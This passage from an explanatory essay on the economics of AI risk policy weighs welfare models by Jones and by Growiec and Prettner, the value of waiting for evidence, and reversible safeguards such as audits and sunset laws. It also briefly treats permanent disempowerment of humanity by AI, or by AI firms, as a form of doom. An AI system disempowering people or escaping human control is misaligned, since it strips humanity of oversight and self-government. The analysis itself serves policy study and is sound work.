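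That limit depends heavily on risk aversion, measured by the parameter θ. At θ = 1.5, their main assumption, extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to welfare, so no amount of growth can compensate for a serious chance of extinction. At θ = 2, the limit is about 0.001%. At θ = 1, welfare can keep rising indefinitely, and the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. These results support spending more on safety than the world does now, but a government could hardly use them to choose an exact budget.

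They are an even poorer guide to the danger from firms. The $10 million figure values a lower risk of dying, so the loss would count as zero if a company disempowered everyone without killing anybody. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment by AI as a form of doom, but their calculations give doom a welfare of zero, as if everyone had died. They also leave out deliberate misuse by people. The worked example's 30% loss of welfare falls between these extremes, and neither model provides a way to check whether 30% is right.

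Jones's main results also include only people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, a 30% loss of welfare for the rest of their lives comes to 12 world-years, not 30. The safeguard would then save 0.018 world-years, slightly less than the 0.02 lost by adopting it. The case for it in the worked example therefore depends partly on people not yet born, even though the abuse lasts only a century.

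Asking people what they would pay to avoid disempowerment would fill part of the gap. But richer people can pay more, so simply adding up the answers would give the most weight to the rich, including the owners of AI companies, who might gain from concentrated control.

### Waiting for better evidence

Since so many of these figures are guesses, a government might prefer to wait for better ones. Suppose the chance of lasting abuse is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.55%, which averages 0.3%. The safeguard loses 0.0125 world-years if the chance is 0.05% and gains 0.0625 if it is 0.55%, so adopting it now is worth 0.025 on average. A government that knew the true chance would adopt the safeguard only if it were 0.55%, for an average gain of about 0.031. Knowing the true chance is therefore worth about 0.006 world-years, or a little over two days of the world's welfare.

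But the safeguard can't help while the government waits. If its costs and benefits are spread evenly over the 15 years, waiting is better only if the government learns the answer within three years. If there is also a 10% chance that the leading firms become powerful enough to block the safeguard in the meantime, the limit falls to about 20 months.

The government could adopt the safeguard now, keep studying the risk, and repeal the safeguard after five years if the risk turned out to be low.

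| Choice | Expected net gain (days of the world's welfare) |
|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard for all 15 years | 9.1 |
| Wait five years, then adopt it only if the risk is high | 7.6 |
| Adopt it now, and repeal it after five years if the risk is low | 10.6 |

Adopting a safeguard early and reconsidering it later works only if the government can repeal it and useful evidence arrives in the meantime. Audits and disclosure rules are good early measures because a legislature can repeal them and they produce much of the evidence it needs. Officials may resist giving up powers they have grown used to, so a law that expires automatically is safer than a promise to review it.

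Irreversibility can be a reason to hold back a technology as well as a policy. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms cannot be undone. He also cites a study suggesting that faster growth could be safer if it gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Delay is more useful if people use the time to build checks on the companies than if the companies use it to gain influence over the government.

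Some policies against concentrated control are just as hard to undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. If a government merges several companies into one project and later wants to divide it, the old competitors may no longer exist and the project may be strong enough to resist. Because so much is still unknown, there is good reason to start with measures that a later government can reverse and to require stronger evidence for irreversible ones.
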